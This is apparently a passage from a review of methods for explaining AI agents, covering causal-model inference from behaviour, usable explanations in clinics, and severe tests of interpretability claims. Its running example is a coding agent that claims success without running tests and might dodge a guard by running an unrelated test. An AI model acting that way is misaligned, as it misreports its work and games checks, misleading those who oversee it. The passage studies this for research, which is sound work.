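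In their main example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments, here called A and B. Blood pressure also affects the outcome. Observers know how often each treatment succeeds at each level of blood pressure. Doctors now want to use the AI for patients who take a second drug that holds blood pressure at one level. Bellot and colleagues give two causal models that fit all the observations. Their equations lead to these success rates:

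| Patients and model | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary patients, either model | 40% | 60% |
| Patients on the second drug, first model | 20% | 80% |
| Patients on the second drug, second model | 80% | 40% |

An AI that learned the first model will choose B for the new patients, and one that learned the second will choose A. The models can disagree because patients' unobserved traits affect both their blood pressure and their response to treatment. The observations show how blood pressure and success are correlated, but not what happens when a drug sets the blood pressure.

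The observations still limit B's advantage over A in the new patients to between −40 and +80 percentage points. Without them, it could be anywhere from −100 to +100. Bellot and colleagues give an exact condition for when such a range rules out a choice. Observing the agent in more settings can narrow the range. However, if we know only that something about the setting has changed, past behaviour doesn't rule out any choice.

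Some of an agent's beliefs are provably impossible to infer from its behaviour alone. For example, one definition of a fair decision is one whose outcome would have been the same if the person had belonged to a different group. An observer can never tell from behaviour alone whether the agent considers its decisions fair in this sense. It is easier to judge whether the agent expects its decisions to do harm, because behaviour at least limits the answer to a range.

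This is compatible with the earlier theorem by Richens and colleagues that a researcher can recover an agent's model of its environment by giving it many different goals. Here the observer can't choose the agent's goals and is trying to predict what the agent will do after the environment changes.

The result is harder to apply to language-model agents because they may not consistently maximise anything. Allowing for imperfect choices makes prediction from behaviour even harder. The proof also doesn't show that anyone can read the agent's causal model from its network, but it gives a strong reason to try for settings that are too rare or too dangerous to test.

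### Explanations that people can use

A researcher's explanation may be accurate and still not help the person using the system. In *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026) draw on embodied theories of mind to argue that people come to understand a system by acting on it and seeing how it responds. On this view, a system is explainable if it gives people reliable ways to check, predict and correct what it does.

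They imagine a clinic that decides whether a patient with chest pain should see a heart specialist the same day. One version uses a score:

score = 1 (abnormal heart trace) + 1 (raised troponin) + 0.5 (over 65) − 1 (clear cause other than the heart)

Troponin is a substance in the blood that can indicate heart damage. A patient who scores 2 or more sees the specialist that day. A patient over 65 with an abnormal trace scores 1.5 while the troponin result is pending and 2.5 if it comes back raised, so the nurse can see exactly why the decision changed.

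In the other version, staff ask a chatbot. It gives a sensible recommendation with reasons. But when a doctor asks what would happen if only the troponin result changed, it replies that this depends on the overall picture. The reasons it gave don't show how its recommendation would change.

Another advantage of the score is that it is the actual decision rule, so someone who understands it has a faithful explanation as well as a usable one. Staff could also learn something dependable about the chatbot without looking inside it, by submitting the same case many times and changing only the troponin result. But they would learn only about cases like that one.

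Pafla and colleagues are sceptical of explanations that researchers build by looking inside networks. They note that one method from Anthropic gave interpretable results for only about 35% of prompts, and that the researchers had to group many of the features by hand. The resulting categories may reflect how the researchers think instead of how the network works. This is a real risk, but researchers can test for it by using the categories to make predictions about new cases. If they have merely imposed the categories, the predictions should often fail.

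Another example from Pafla and colleagues shows that people need different explanations for different purposes. A clinic's screen starts calling numbers out of order, and people stop queuing in order. An AI assistant displays the medical reasons, which don't help. The queue recovers when a clerk announces that the next two calls are emergencies and that number 10 will follow. That announcement is enough for the people waiting, but an engineer checking whether the software ranked the emergencies correctly would need the assistant's reasons, or better ones. Pafla and colleagues restrict their argument to open-ended chatbots in everyday use and accept that internal methods can help experts audit and debug systems.

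Zhu and colleagues also judge explanations by their use, in this case to the people responsible for an agent's safety. They propose asking whether an explanation helps these people predict, prevent and diagnose failures better than before. Experts in the relevant field would use the explanation in realistic safety checks, and researchers would measure whether the system became safer. Zhu and colleagues also suggest building test systems with deliberate faults. As with Jonas and Kording's chip, researchers would know the right answer and could tell whether a method finds it.

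SHAP, a popular explanation method, is unsuitable for whole agents. It scores each feature of an input by the average difference the feature makes when added to various combinations of the others. That is reasonable for a classifier whose features can be present or absent independently. But the parts of an agent depend on one another, so most combinations don't work at all. For example, neither a scaffold without a network nor a network with no means of acting can complete any tasks.

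A useful explanation can still name the wrong cause, so usefulness alone is not a sufficient test. Suppose an agent fails on Mondays because of a weekly server update. Its team notices only the day and stops using the agent on Mondays. This works until someone moves the update to Tuesday. The team would have found its mistake sooner if it had moved the update deliberately.

### Three kinds of prediction

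The strengths and gaps in these positions suggest testing an explanation by what it correctly predicts in three situations:

- **When someone alters the network**, for example by removing a component or patching an activation.
- **When someone alters the surroundings**, for example by changing a tool, an instruction or the scaffold's stopping rule.
- **In settings that played no part in building the explanation**, such as new tasks or longer runs.

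Predicting how an altered network will behave can distinguish between methods that give the same outputs, such as the two ways of adding numbers. Beer's explanation of the simulated agent passed such a test when disabling one connection made the agent overshoot a circle, as predicted. Altering the surroundings tests claims about causes outside the network, and would have exposed the team's mistake about Mondays. Trying new settings tests whether a finding depends on the examples the researchers happened to choose, as the electric-fish findings did before anyone tried local signals.

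A correct prediction is weak evidence for an explanation if it would probably have come true even if the explanation were false. Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, an idea from the philosopher Deborah Mayo. A test is severe if a false hypothesis would almost certainly fail it. Suppose an agent finishes without running its tests in 60% of its runs, and a researcher thinks one component of the network is responsible. The researcher removes the component and runs the agent 20 more times, and it skips its tests in at most six of those runs. If removing the component made no difference, a result that low would occur less than 1% of the time.

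The researcher must also rule out that any damage of that size would have had the same effect. In the tool-call study, for instance, strong steering in a random direction could also stop many calls. The researcher should remove other components of similar size for comparison. They should also check that the altered agent can still edit programs, because an agent too damaged to finish any task would also never finish one without testing.

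### One act, explained three ways

These tests apply to the coding agent that edits a program and announces success without running the program's tests. For each grade of explanation, the table gives an invented example and what it predicts.

| Explanation | Altered network | Altered surroundings | New setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Weights-only:** one component favours closing messages after edits | Removing the component makes untested finishes rarer | Nothing definite about how a different tool report would affect the component | The tendency appears in other editing tasks |
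| **Internal:** activations from the report "file saved" make a closing message likely | Patching in activations from the report "file saved, tests not run" makes a closing message less likely | Changing the report itself has the same effect | The patch also works for other programs |
| **Coupled:** the tool reports only "file saved", and the scaffold accepts a closing message without test results | A network that always runs the tests doesn't finish untested in the same scaffold | A guard that rejects untested finishes keeps the run going | The same network also finishes untested in other scaffolds with similar reports and no guard |

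The weights-only explanation makes a clear prediction about what removing the component will do, but testing it requires running the altered network, which makes the explanation internal. Reading the weights could still save a lot of work by showing which of thousands of components to remove first.

The internal explanation could pass all three tests as an account of why the network wrote the closing message, but not of why the scaffold let the run end there.

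Adding the guard is a weak test of the coupled explanation. The guard's code rejects any finish without test results, so untested finishes would disappear whatever had caused them. Changing only the wording of the tool report is a stronger test, because the agent could still skip the tests. The researcher should also count how many programs work at the end. If the guard raised the share of runs with tests from 40% to 100% but the share of working programs only from 50% to 55%, the missing guard would explain the skipped tests but very little of the failure to repair programs.

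After the guard rejects a closing message, the agent might run the tests and fix the program, run a test unrelated to the edit, or repeat its claim until it reaches the turn limit. The guard's code is the same in each case, so to predict which will happen, an investigator needs to know how the network responds to the rejection.
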